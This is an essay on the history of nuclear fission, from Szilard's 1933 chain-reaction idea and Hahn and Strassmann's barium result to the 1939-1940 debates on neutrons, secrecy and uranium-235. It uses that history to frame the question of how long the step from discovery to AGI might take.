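# From the discovery of nuclear fission to the first atomic bomb, and what the interval suggests about AGI

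## What an atomic bomb requires, and when the clock starts

An atomic bomb gets its explosive energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The United States exploded the first one on 16 July 1945 near Alamogordo, New Mexico, in a test code-named Trinity. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission six years and seven months earlier, and the US Army's bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, was less than three years old. Because the bomb followed the discovery so quickly, people compare other technologies to it, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can. The value of this comparison depends on what had to be in place before a bomb could be built, and on when one starts counting.

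### Nuclei, neutrons and fission

Every atom has a small, dense nucleus made of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the element and its chemistry, so any nucleus with 92 protons is uranium. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Over 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons in each nucleus, and 0.7 percent is uranium-235, with 143, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010). The two isotopes are chemically indistinguishable, but only uranium-235 sustains an explosive chain reaction.

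The British physicist James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932, and it proved an excellent projectile. Until then experimenters had bombarded nuclei with protons and other positively charged particles, which the positive charge of the target repels; Gosling puts the rate of direct hits at roughly one in a million. A neutron meets no such resistance. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs one, it can split into two lighter nuclei and release energy and a few spare neutrons. The physicist Shoji Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, writes out one version of the reaction:

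n + ²³⁵U → ¹⁴⁴Ba + ⁸⁹Kr + 3n

Here n is a neutron, Ba is barium and Kr is krypton. The protons and neutrons add up to 236 on each side, but the products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron. The missing mass appears as energy, about 200 million electronvolts per nucleus. Burning paper yields a few electronvolts per molecule. Uranium-235 can also split in dozens of other ways, and each split releases about 2.5 neutrons on average.

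### Why one neutron per fission is not enough

Those spare neutrons can cause a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one fission cause further fissions, but they do not guarantee one. The physicist Henry Smyth explained why in the US government's official account of August 1945, in a chapter available as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*. A neutron causes no further fission if it escapes the material, if uranium absorbs it without splitting, or if an impurity absorbs it. A chain reaction therefore depends on the average number of neutrons per fission that go on to cause another fission. This number is called k.

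If k is 0.9, each generation of fissions is a tenth smaller than the one before, and a reaction that starts with a thousand fissions dies out well before the eightieth generation. If k is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power reactor. If k is 1.1, a single fission leads to about 2,000 in the eightieth generation. If k is 2, the number doubles every generation and reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after 80 doublings. All the generations up to that point add up to about twice that, 2.4 × 10²⁴. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so 80 doublings from one fission would split nearly all of them.

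*Explosive chain reaction*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, also gives a count of 80 doublings. By its figures, they take a millionth of a second and release as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT. Half of the fissions occur in the last generation and more than 99 percent in the last seven. If the metal flies apart ten generations early, it releases only about a thousandth of that energy.

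A larger lump of material loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because neutrons escape through the surface while fissions occur throughout the volume. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight. The critical mass is the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction in a given shape and surroundings. Early estimates for uranium ranged from tons down to less than a kilogram.

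### Slow neutrons for a reactor, fast ones for a bomb

Physicists express the likelihood of each reaction as a cross section, the area of the target that a nucleus in effect presents to a passing neutron, measured in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). A nucleus has separate cross sections for fission, for capture without fission and for scattering, and all of them change with the speed of the neutron (Department of Energy, *Cross Section*). The fission cross section of uranium-235 is much larger for slow neutrons than for the fast neutrons that matter in a bomb, for which the modern value is about 1.2 barns (Chadwick, 2021, *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*).

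Fission releases fast neutrons. As they slow down, they pass through an intermediate range of speeds in which uranium-238 readily captures them, and natural uranium has about 140 nuclei of uranium-238 for every one of uranium-235. Too few neutrons remain to keep a chain reaction going in the natural metal alone. Adding a moderator can make a chain reaction possible. A moderator is a substance made of light atoms, such as graphite or heavy water (water that contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen), and neutrons lose speed each time they bounce off its nuclei. If lumps of uranium sit at intervals inside a block of moderator, many neutrons slow down between the lumps, away from the uranium-238, and re-enter the uranium at speeds where they are most likely to split uranium-235.

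This arrangement is a nuclear reactor, and it can run on natural uranium. It is far too large to serve as a bomb. Its chain reaction also depends on slow neutrons and builds up so gradually that the heat would drive the material apart before much of it had reacted. A bomb needs a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons, which requires a concentrated fissile material, either uranium highly enriched in uranium-235 or plutonium.

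### Two routes to the material

Isotope separation, which raises the share of uranium-235 by physical means, was one way to obtain such a material. The only useful difference between the isotopes is about 1 percent in weight. Smyth noted that by 1940 nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale except those of hydrogen, where one weighs twice as much as the other. Several methods were already known in principle. A magnetic field bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply. Lighter gas molecules pass through a porous barrier more readily, and in a spinning centrifuge they gather nearer the centre. In a liquid between a hot and a cold wall, the lighter isotope tends towards the hot side. But each method either separated the isotopes only slightly at each pass or handled tiny quantities. According to Gosling, a single mass spectrometer of 1940, which used the magnetic method, would have needed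 27,000 years to separate one gram.

The alternative was to make plutonium, element 94, which scientists at Berkeley first identified in early 1941. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days into neptunium, element 93, and then into plutonium-239. A working reactor contains plenty of both uranium-238 and neutrons, so it produces plutonium as it runs. Since plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used uranium without isotope separation. This route made use of the common isotope, which was an obstacle to making a uranium bomb, but it required a reactor, and nobody had built one before December 1942.

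### Ord's diagram of prerequisites

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) drew the requirements as nested boxes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. A programme had to complete every box in a vertical stack, but only one of the boxes placed side by side. The table below restates his diagram.

| Goal | Every one of these | At least one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Any atomic bomb | Discovery of fission; idea of a chain reaction; major political commitment; development of a bomb | Uranium-235 bomb, or plutonium bomb |
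| Uranium-235 bomb | Idea of a fast-neutron bomb; natural uranium; isotope separation; a "gun-type" design, which fires one piece of uranium into another | Separation by centrifuge, magnetic field, gas diffusion or thermal diffusion |
| Plutonium bomb | Idea of using plutonium; natural uranium; efficient reactor layout; a working reactor; chemical extraction; an "implosion" design, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium inward | Graphite or heavy water as moderator |

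The combinations make six complete paths to a bomb, four through uranium-235 and two through plutonium. Ord would count five, because thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade and he included it only for completeness.

Money can shorten the work more when any one of several methods will do than when all of them are needed. Suppose three methods of separation each have an even, independent chance of succeeding in time. A government that backs all three has seven chances in eight of getting at least one, but only one chance in eight if it needs all three. Crash programmes, which use money and priority to save time, typically make parallel attempts of this kind, and the bomb project could use them at several points. For example, many scientists at first thought the centrifuge was the best hope for separating uranium, but when the US programme dropped it in 1942,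 the work continued by other methods. Fission had no such substitute, so until someone discovered it, parallel projects had nothing to pursue.

Political commitment is less clearly a strict requirement. Ord includes it because the scientific and industrial work would have been impossible "within a reasonable time frame" without it. Unlike fission, without which no bomb was possible, political commitment was needed only to get the bomb soon. Ord also cautions that the diagram leaves out the order of events and the ways one line of work helped another without being necessary for it. For example, physicists learned things about uranium from reactors that helped with the uranium-235 bomb, though that bomb did not strictly need a reactor.

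The diagram is also drawn with hindsight. Nobody in 1939 could have listed its boxes or said which would be hard. Every country with a programme began designing reactors before it had thought of a plutonium bomb, so each had made some progress toward one without knowing it.

Ord roughly distinguishes steps that needed "insight", the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, from steps that needed "grind", the steady progress that comes from large sums of money or large numbers of less skilled workers. He treats these as two ends of a scale. Discovering that uranium splits is near the insight end, and running a separation plant is near the grind end.

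### Four starting dates

The first two boxes were complete long before the rest, so one can defensibly count the time the bomb took from several dates. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, thought of a neutron chain reaction in September 1933 but knew of no element that would sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, discovered fission in December 1938. The MAUD Committee, a panel of physicists advising the British government, reported on 2 July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. On 17 September 1942 the US Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in charge of the Manhattan Project.

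| Starting point | Date | Interval to the Trinity test | Still missing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of a neutron chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 10 months | Any known reaction that would sustain it |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months | Evidence that fission releases enough neutrons; a source of fissile material |
| British feasibility report | July 1941 | 4 years | An American decision to build; a working reactor; separation plants |
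| Appointment of Groves | September 1942 | 2 years 10 months | A working reactor; production plants; a bomb laboratory |

Gosling starts "the road to the atomic bomb" even earlier, in 1919, when Ernest Rutherford first artificially turned one element into another. That makes the interval 26 years. But no one in 1919 had detected a neutron or had a particular weapon in mind, so that interval measures the growth of nuclear physics in general. The date of Szilard's idea is the earliest of these at which someone had thought of the essential mechanism.

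December 1938 is the natural starting point for measuring the time from scientific discovery to weapon, and Ord uses it. He divides the next six and a half years by how much attention the US government gave the subject: about half a year with no serious involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. His own dates make the first period closer to nine months, since he counts from the publication of the discovery of fission in January 1939 to the creation of a government committee that October. This small correction doesn't change his main finding that the United States was hardly trying to build a bomb for more than half of the interval.

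The four years from July 1941 end with the Trinity test of a plutonium device. The MAUD report had dismissed plutonium and recommended a uranium-235 bomb, with material from gas diffusion. Counting instead to 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped an untested uranium-235 bomb on Hiroshima, adds only three weeks. By Gosling's account, the report estimated that a bomb could be ready in roughly two years, so either way the work took about twice as long as the committee had expected.

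Counting from Groves's appointment in September 1942 gives the shortest interval, under three years, and the most credit to military organisation. The project did move quickly under Groves, who chose the Tennessee site for the uranium plants two days after he was appointed. But others had already supplied much of the insight. Physicists had discovered fission, identified plutonium and shown that it was fissionable, and Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had separated small samples of uranium-235. There were also 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore in storage on Staten Island.

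The longest of the four intervals is about four times the shortest, and the choice of interval tends to suggest an explanation for how long the bomb took. Counting from 1933 emphasizes the five years in which nobody knew that uranium could split, a delay that no construction budget could have removed. Counting from 1942 includes almost nothing but design and building under wartime priority. Neither date settles whether the bomb came quickly because it took few further discoveries once fission was found, because a government at war spent whatever the work required, or for both reasons.

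## 1932–1938: a chain reaction imagined, fission overlooked

### Why Rutherford called atomic power moonshine

Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932 gave physicists a projectile that nuclei do not repel, but most of them still saw no prospect of power from the atom. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who ran the Cambridge laboratory where Chadwick worked, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that breaking up atoms was a very poor source of energy. He said anyone who expected power from it was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's report in *The Times*, which Today in Science History reproduces. By 13 September the Ashburton Guardian in New Zealand had printed a cabled summary, *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

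Rutherford was discussing experiments in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired accelerated protons at atoms, and he was right about them. If each proton carries 100,000 electronvolts and one in a million causes a reaction, each reaction takes 100 billion electronvolts. Even the fission of uranium, which nobody yet knew about, releases only about 200 million, so the experimenter would put in 500 times as much energy as he got out. Firing more protons would not help, because the energy put in and the energy released would rise in proportion.

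Neutrons seemed to do little to solve this problem, because physicists needed charged particles to make them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes the usual source as a mixture of radium and beryllium, in which alpha particles (helium nuclei) from the radium knock neutrons out of the beryllium. Most of the alpha particles miss the beryllium nuclei. Neutrons could produce a net gain in energy only if the reaction they caused released more neutrons.

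Rutherford also went beyond his evidence when he said that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent. His forecast covered undiscovered reactions as well as those he had studied.

### Szilard's idea and the search for an element

Szilard had left Germany for England that year, after Hitler came to power. According to Istvan Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard read the report of Rutherford's speech in *The Times* and was still thinking about it when he stopped at a traffic light. As he crossed the road, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. The reaction would supply its own neutrons, so Rutherford's objection would no longer apply.

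The story depends on Szilard's own recollections, recorded decades later, and historians dispute the exact timing. Accounts also differ on the street corner. Hargittai puts it at Russell Square, while *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, an exhibit from UC San Diego, which keeps his papers, puts it at Southampton Row and High Holborn. Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel that imagined atomic bombs, and he remembered thinking of bombs as well as industrial power. The scene is now often retold, including in If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which uses it in an argument about AI risk.

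Szilard's first candidate for the element was beryllium. One can think of a beryllium nucleus as two helium nuclei and a spare neutron. By the atomic masses that physicists then accepted, beryllium weighed slightly more than those parts did separately, so it should have fallen apart and released energy. Since it didn't, Szilard guessed that something was holding it together and that a neutron might trigger the breakup.

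Szilard found little enthusiasm for the idea. He recalled the physicist Patrick Blackett telling him that he would have no luck with such fantastic schemes in England, but perhaps he would in Russia. Szilard then thought of hiring someone to work through all 92 known elements, and he asked Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and Zionist leader, to help him raise the £2,000 he needed. Hargittai writes that Szilard never made a systematic search because he lacked the money.

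### What the patent contained

Szilard applied for patents. On 28 June 1934 he filed the application that became GB630,726, which he added to in July and completed in April 1935. He assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and the Patent Office did not publish it until September 1949.

It claimed the production of energy and radioactive materials by a neutron chain reaction. Its main example alternated two steps:

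¹²C + ²n → ¹³C + n

⁹Be + n → ⁸Be + ²n

Here C is carbon, Be is beryllium, n is an ordinary neutron and ²n is a "heavy" neutron with twice the mass. Carbon absorbs a heavy neutron and gives off an ordinary one, and beryllium turns the ordinary one back into a heavy one. By modern masses, the two steps together release about 3.3 million electronvolts, roughly a sixtieth of what a fission releases. More seriously, each round uses up one heavy neutron and returns only one, so k, as defined in the last section, is 1 at best. The reaction can't grow, and any neutron that escapes ends its chain.

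There was also no good evidence for heavy neutrons. Szilard believed that experiments pointed to particles with two or even four times the neutron's mass, and in the completed patent he called it essential that two kinds of neutron take part. He was wrong, because a fission chain reaction needs only ordinary neutrons.

A second example came closer:

⁹Be + n → ⁸Be + n + n

This reaction turns one neutron into two, the doubling Szilard had wanted from the start. But it absorbs 1.67 million electronvolts, calculated from modern mass values. The incoming neutron has to supply that energy, and the two outgoing neutrons share what remains. After a few rounds, none of the neutrons has enough energy to cause the reaction again.

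Szilard's most accurate passage, in a patent application of March 1934, was left out of the published patent. It described "pure neutron chains", made up of ordinary neutrons alone. These would require what he called a metastable element, one heavy enough to release energy when it broke into parts, and he gave uranium and thorium as examples. Uranium was the right choice, but his reason for it was poor. He cited the alpha particles that both elements emit, but elements that are useless for a chain reaction can emit them too. He also did not foresee that the uranium nucleus would split into two large pieces.

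### Neither a bomb nor a working reactor

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, has examined the patent and concluded that most of it concerns a device that would take in energy and at best multiply it a little. In his reading, it describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor. He thinks it would have been reasonable in 1934 to dismiss the scheme as too speculative, and even to take Szilard for something of a crank, but he credits Szilard with having a framework ready when fission was discovered.

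A commenter on Wellerstein's post who had researched the patent's history objected that the physics was better than this. Rutherford had suggested heavy neutrons in 1920. Patent applicants use broad terms on purpose, so some of what looks like confusion may be ordinary drafting. The masses published at the time implied that the beryllium reaction should release energy, so the error came from the mass measurements.

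In *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard*, Szilard recalls that physicists in 1934 generally thought beryllium heavy enough to break up on its own. He and six colleagues tested this by firing X-rays at it and raising the voltage until neutrons came out. This took somewhere between 1.5 and 2 million electronvolts, which fits the modern figure of 1.67 million and shows that the nucleus is stable. The result helped persuade the physicist Hans Bethe that the accepted mass of helium was wrong. It also counted against beryllium as a candidate for a chain reaction, though it was Szilard's own favourite.

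The objection has some merit for the bomb, too. In an undated draft, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, Szilard calculated how thick a hollow sphere of chain-reacting material would have to be for a weak source of neutrons inside it to start a very strong reaction. Above this critical thickness, he wrote, one could produce an explosion. His equation balances the neutrons that the material produces against those that drift out of it. It implies that the critical thickness is proportional to the distance a neutron travels between collisions and to the square root of the number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron. If only one collision in a hundred produces a neutron, the layer must be ten times as thick as it would be if every collision did. Surrounding the sphere with water or lead would reduce the thickness needed, because some of the escaping neutrons would bounce back.

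This is essentially the idea of a critical mass, worked out for a material that nobody had. The patent examiner complained that the discussion of critical thickness was not clear enough and asked for an explanation of the word "neutrino", according to a list of his queries that a draughtsman, W. J. Bowstead (1935), passed on to Szilard's side.

Wellerstein replied to the commenter that one should not pick out the correct parts of a document and match them to what physicists learned later. An explosion requires reactions fast enough to release much energy before the material comes apart, and Szilard had no way of knowing whether his would be. Wellerstein's argument is stronger on this point. The draft shows that Szilard understood what a chain reaction would do if one existed, but neither Wellerstein nor the commenter cites evidence from 1934 that uranium, or anything else, would give off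 the neutrons to sustain one.

Szilard kept looking for four more years. Indium attracted him because it has only two natural isotopes but showed three different rates of radioactive decay after exposure to neutrons, which suggested that neutrons might be splitting it. In 1938 he spent two weeks on experiments in Rochester, New York, and found that one of the three came from an ordinary indium nucleus in an excited state. He then gave up. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 asking it to withdraw the patent. He reversed the request by telegram on 26 January 1939, after hearing that uranium splits.

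### Fission in Rome, taken for new elements

Physicists began splitting uranium without knowing it in 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons, up to uranium, the heaviest then known. Nuclei of the heavier elements typically absorbed the neutron and then underwent beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus moves up one place in the periodic table. In uranium, the same process should produce element 93, and perhaps 94 after another decay.

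The uranium did become radioactive, and Fermi concluded that he had made both. *The search for superheavy elements* (2017) notes that his group held this view for a time. *Maria Goeppert Mayer's Theoretical Work on Rare-Earth and Transuranic Elements* (2008) explains that the supposed element 93 was actually a mixture of fission products. Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize in Physics, partly for demonstrating "new radioactive elements produced by neutron irradiation", and in his prize lecture he called the two elements ausenium and hesperium.

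The German chemist Ida Noddack objected almost at once. In a 1934 paper, quoted in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024), she wrote that the nucleus might conceivably break into "several large fragments". These would be isotopes of known elements, but not of uranium's neighbours in the periodic table. A chemist who checked only the neighbours would miss them, so ruling out the neighbours did not prove that a new element was present.

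Nobody followed this up. *Nuclear fission and fusion in a random-walk model* (2022) notes this but gives no reason. One likely reason is that she had no experiment or mechanism to support her suggestion. In every nuclear reaction then known, the nucleus gained or lost only a few particles. Most physicists probably thought a slow neutron was much less likely to break the heaviest nucleus in two than to turn it into the next element in the periodic table.

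The claim that uranium produced new elements then gained more support. The physicist Lise Meitner persuaded Hahn to join her in studying irradiated uranium in Berlin, and Strassmann, Hahn's young assistant, worked with them. They repeated and extended Fermi's experiments. By 1938 the three had published a dozen papers in favour of elements beyond uranium, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). Irène Joliot-Curie's team in Paris got similar results and had trouble interpreting them. So the error survived four years of work by some of the best laboratories in Europe. They all had uranium, neutrons and capable chemists, but more experiments of the same kind had mostly added detail to the wrong interpretation.

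### Barium

Meitner, who was of Jewish descent, lost the protection of her Austrian nationality when Germany annexed Austria in 1938. She fled to Stockholm and kept up with the work by letter. In December, Hahn and Strassmann separated the products of irradiated uranium. They had expected radium, element 88, which would have meant that uranium had lost only a few small pieces. As *Nuclear fission* (2026) recounts, they found barium, element 56, which has little more than half as many protons as uranium. Radium and barium belong to the same chemical family and are easy to confuse, so confirming the result took exacting chemistry.

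Hahn and Strassmann published their result on 6 January 1939 without explaining it. They wrote that it contradicted everything previously seen in nuclear physics, according to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007). Meitner already had an explanation. Hahn had written to her about the barium, and she had worked on the problem over Christmas with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch.

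They started from George Gamow and Niels Bohr's model, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the drop together, while the electrical repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. In uranium, with 92 protons, the two nearly balance. A neutron can stretch the drop, and if it stretches far enough, the repulsion overcomes the force holding it together and the drop divides. If one part is barium, with 56 protons, the other must have the remaining 36, which makes it krypton.

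Meitner and Frisch then checked whether the energy added up. Two fragments with that much positive charge, starting almost in contact, would repel each other with an energy of about 200 million electronvolts. Meitner estimated that the fragments would together be lighter than the original nucleus by about a fifth of the mass of a proton, which is equivalent to almost the same amount of energy. The neutron only had to start the process, because the uranium nucleus already held the energy for it. Frisch borrowed the name "fission" from biologists, who used it for cell division.

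Their paper also suggested that one of the radioactive products really was uranium-239, which would decay into element 93, the first step toward plutonium. Emilio Segrè, who had worked with Fermi in Rome, later looked for element 93 at Berkeley. He had it in his sample but mistook it for a fission product, the reverse of Fermi's earlier error of taking fission products for new elements.

### Counting from 1933

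In the five years and three months between Szilard's idea and the barium result, there was a name, a secret patent and a rough theory of critical size for the chain reaction, but no known reaction that could drive it. Hardly anyone except Szilard was looking for one, and he stopped in December 1938, the month Hahn and Strassmann found the barium. Someone judging by his search that month would have thought a bomb further off than it had seemed in 1933.

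The £2,000 that Szilard wanted for a search of all 92 elements for extra neutrons might have shortened this wait, because the search would have reached uranium. No construction budget could have done so. Szilard's defender in the comments argues that he never tested uranium himself because he trusted Fermi's and Hahn's accounts of it, and that he would otherwise have found the neutrons because he was looking for them. This is speculative but plausible. Fermi's group and the Berlin chemists were trying to identify radioactive products, so they could easily have overlooked a few extra neutrons.

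The delay thus depended partly on what people looked for in an experiment they could already perform. If they had discovered fission earlier, governments might have been able to choose whether to build a bomb while Europe was still at peace. Counting from 1933 measures the time between imagining a chain reaction and finding a mechanism for it, which could easily have been years shorter or longer. Because Szilard had already thought about chain reactions, he knew when he heard about fission in January 1939 that the next thing to find out was whether the splitting nucleus gave off neutrons.

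## 1939 to early 1940: physicists learn that a chain reaction is possible and doubt that a bomb is

### The news crosses the Atlantic

Frisch told Niels Bohr about fission in Copenhagen on 3 January 1939, four days before Bohr sailed for the United States. Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools not to see it sooner. He reached New York on 16 January, hoping to keep quiet until Meitner and Frisch's paper appeared, but the news came out at a meeting in Princeton the same day. The historians Lawrence Badash, Elizabeth Hodes and Adolph Tiddens trace the spread of the news almost day by day in *Nuclear fission*.

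A laboratory that already worked with neutrons could check the claim within days. The fragments of a split nucleus fly apart with enough energy to produce a tall spike on an oscilloscope. Frisch saw the spikes on 13 January. John Dunning's group at Columbia University in New York, where Fermi had just arrived from fascist Italy, saw them on 25 January. Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery at a physics conference in Washington the next day, and groups in Washington and Baltimore confirmed it on 28 January. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about it in a newspaper while having his hair cut and ran out before the barber had finished. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory, at first offered him a proof that fission was impossible. Within minutes of seeing the spikes, Oppenheimer suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

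According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. Now Fermi, Oppenheimer and, in Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie thought of it independently within about a week. Ord's count may be slightly low, because Dunning wrote in his notebook on 26 January that he had been considering one since 1932–35. Still, the idea was clearly much easier to think of once a suitable nuclear reaction was known.

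The possibility of a chain reaction was not obvious to everyone. Frisch missed it, and when a colleague in Copenhagen suggested it, he objected that such a reaction would have left no uranium deposits in the ground. The deposits survive, even though a chain reaction is possible, because natural ore contains other elements that absorb neutrons and lacks the careful arrangement of uranium and moderator that a reactor needs.

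### Fermi's ten percent

Physicists had good reason to expect fission to release neutrons. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons for each proton than medium-sized ones. A uranium-235 nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron contains 144 neutrons, whereas the heaviest stable isotopes of barium and krypton contain 82 and 50, or 132 in total. If uranium splits into those two elements, the fragments have about a dozen neutrons too many. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled seeing immediately that the fragments must give some off. But beta decay can also correct such an excess, so physicists had to test whether fission released neutrons.

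Szilard, by then living in New York, heard about fission in early January from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton. He wanted to warn Fermi to keep any talk of neutrons secret, but he caught a bad cold. When he recovered, he learned that Fermi had already discussed the possibility in Washington. He asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to pass on his warning, and a few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

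The two of them went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not a remote possibility "if it means that we may die of it".

Szilard places this conversation between the Washington conference, which opened on 26 January 1939, and a letter he wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February. *If Anyone Builds It* goes from Szilard's idea of 1933 to this exchange without mentioning the discovery of fission in between, and asks what physical argument Fermi could have had for his doubts. Part of the answer is that, at that date, Fermi was guessing the result of an experiment nobody had done. He soon set one up himself.

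The story comes from tapes Szilard recorded about twenty years later, and a letter he wrote in August 1939 makes the contrast between the two men less sharp. He wrote that he had realised in January that there was "a remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium, the same phrase he later attributed to Fermi. They may have disagreed less about the odds than about what to do. As Szilard saw it, both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

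### Counting the neutrons

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. He put it inside a block of beryllium, because the radium's gamma rays release slow neutrons from beryllium. Any fast neutrons that appeared when he placed uranium nearby had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn tried this at Columbia and saw the fast neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi had been having trouble with an experiment of a different design because his neutron source emitted fast neutrons. The experiment worked after he borrowed Szilard's source.

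In Paris, Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found at about the same time that fission releases neutrons. They reported this in *Nature* on 18 March, and on 22 April they put the average at 3.5 per fission. The Columbia experiments gave about 2, according to *Nuclear fission*. The true average is about 2.5, between the two results.

The difference between 2 and 3.5 mattered to anyone trying to build a reactor. For k to reach 1, half of the neutrons must cause another fission if each fission releases 2, but only 29 percent if each releases 3.5. The true value requires 40 percent. Both groups had therefore shown that a chain reaction was possible in principle, but neither had shown that any real arrangement of uranium would waste few enough neutrons to sustain one.

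Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson spent the spring testing uranium in water, which acted as a moderator by slowing the neutrons. They found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed and concluded that such a system would probably sustain a chain reaction. Then the physicist George Placzek visited and pointed out that they were wrong, because the water absorbed neutrons too. If they used less water, the neutrons would slow down less quickly and the uranium would capture more of them without splitting. Placzek recommended helium instead. Szilard turned to graphite, and by early July his calculations looked promising.

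### The attempt at secrecy

Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so he wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to stop publishing on fission if it turned out to release neutrons. He proposed this to Joliot-Curie in his letter of 2 February. In March the two Columbia groups sent their results to the *Physical Review* to establish the date, but asked the editor to delay publication. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then argued for secrecy with Fermi in Washington. Fermi favoured publication but agreed to go along with the majority.

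The agreement collapsed almost at once, when they heard about the first Paris paper. Fermi now saw no point in withholding their results. Szilard argued that the French would eventually have to join in, since the Americans would see French results while keeping their own secret. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, had to decide, and after hesitating for a few weeks he chose to publish. By Szilard's account, a misunderstanding was part of the reason. Rabi assumed the Columbia results had leaked because a physicist in Illinois knew them, but Szilard had told the physicist personally and sworn him to secrecy.

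So Szilard lost this argument in 1939, although *If Anyone Builds It* says that Fermi lost the argument. American physicists did not censor themselves effectively until mid-1940. In the spring of 1940, Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but withheld it after Pegram took Szilard's side.

It's hard to say how much an earlier agreement would have achieved. The April paper from Paris prompted scientists in both Germany and Britain to approach their governments within days, so publication did speed things up. But Szilard's experiment took one afternoon with rented radium, and several groups had independently thought of looking for neutrons. An agreement could probably have delayed a competent German group by months, but it could not have stopped the group from finding the neutrons.

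### The wrong isotope

By the time physicists had counted the neutrons, Bohr had found a reason to doubt that uranium could make a bomb. In February 1939 he suggested that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope, uranium-235. He and John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, published a full theory of fission in September.

Their argument depends on how much energy a nucleus gains when it absorbs a neutron. It takes roughly 6 million electronvolts to stretch a uranium nucleus to breaking point. Neutrons bind more tightly in pairs, and uranium-235 has an odd number of them, 143. When it absorbs one more, it completes a pair and gains about 6.5 million electronvolts by modern figures, which is enough to split it even if the neutron is barely moving. Uranium-238 has an even number of neutrons, 146, so an added neutron is left unpaired and the nucleus gains only about 4.8 million electronvolts. Only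 a fast neutron has enough energy of motion to make up the difference.

Not everyone was convinced, and Fermi guessed that uranium-238 was responsible. Settling the question required separate samples of the two isotopes. Alfred Nier, at the University of Minnesota, collected minute amounts with a mass spectrometer, and Dunning's group at Columbia bombarded them with slow neutrons. By March 1940 they had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, as Bohr had argued.

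This was tolerable for a reactor, where a moderator can slow the neutrons, but discouraging for a bomb, which needs fast ones. Fast neutrons can split uranium-238, but too few of those released by fission keep enough energy to do so. The reaction therefore dies out, and no amount of ordinary uranium would explode. The only form of uranium that might explode was uranium-235, which someone would first have to separate.

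Bohr drew this conclusion well before the experiment confirmed his theory. On 16 April 1939 he discussed the possibility of a bomb with Placzek, Wigner, Wheeler and others at Princeton and argued that nobody could separate enough uranium-235. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. In a later, better-known version of the remark, he says it would mean turning the whole country into a factory.

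Bohr's doubts were more about industry than physics. At a meeting of the American Physical Society two weeks later, he argued that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. He was right that separating the isotope was the main obstacle, and it became the largest part of the US programme. But he greatly overestimated how much of a country's effort it would take. He had little to base an estimate on in 1939, because no one had designed a separation plant.

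### The letter to Roosevelt

The US government had its first warning in March 1939, when Pegram arranged for Fermi to brief the Navy. Pegram wrote that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive, but added that he thought this unlikely. The officers were more interested in powering submarines, which could stay submerged indefinitely if their engines needed no oxygen. The Navy offered $1,500 for research at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which declined the money but agreed to do the work.

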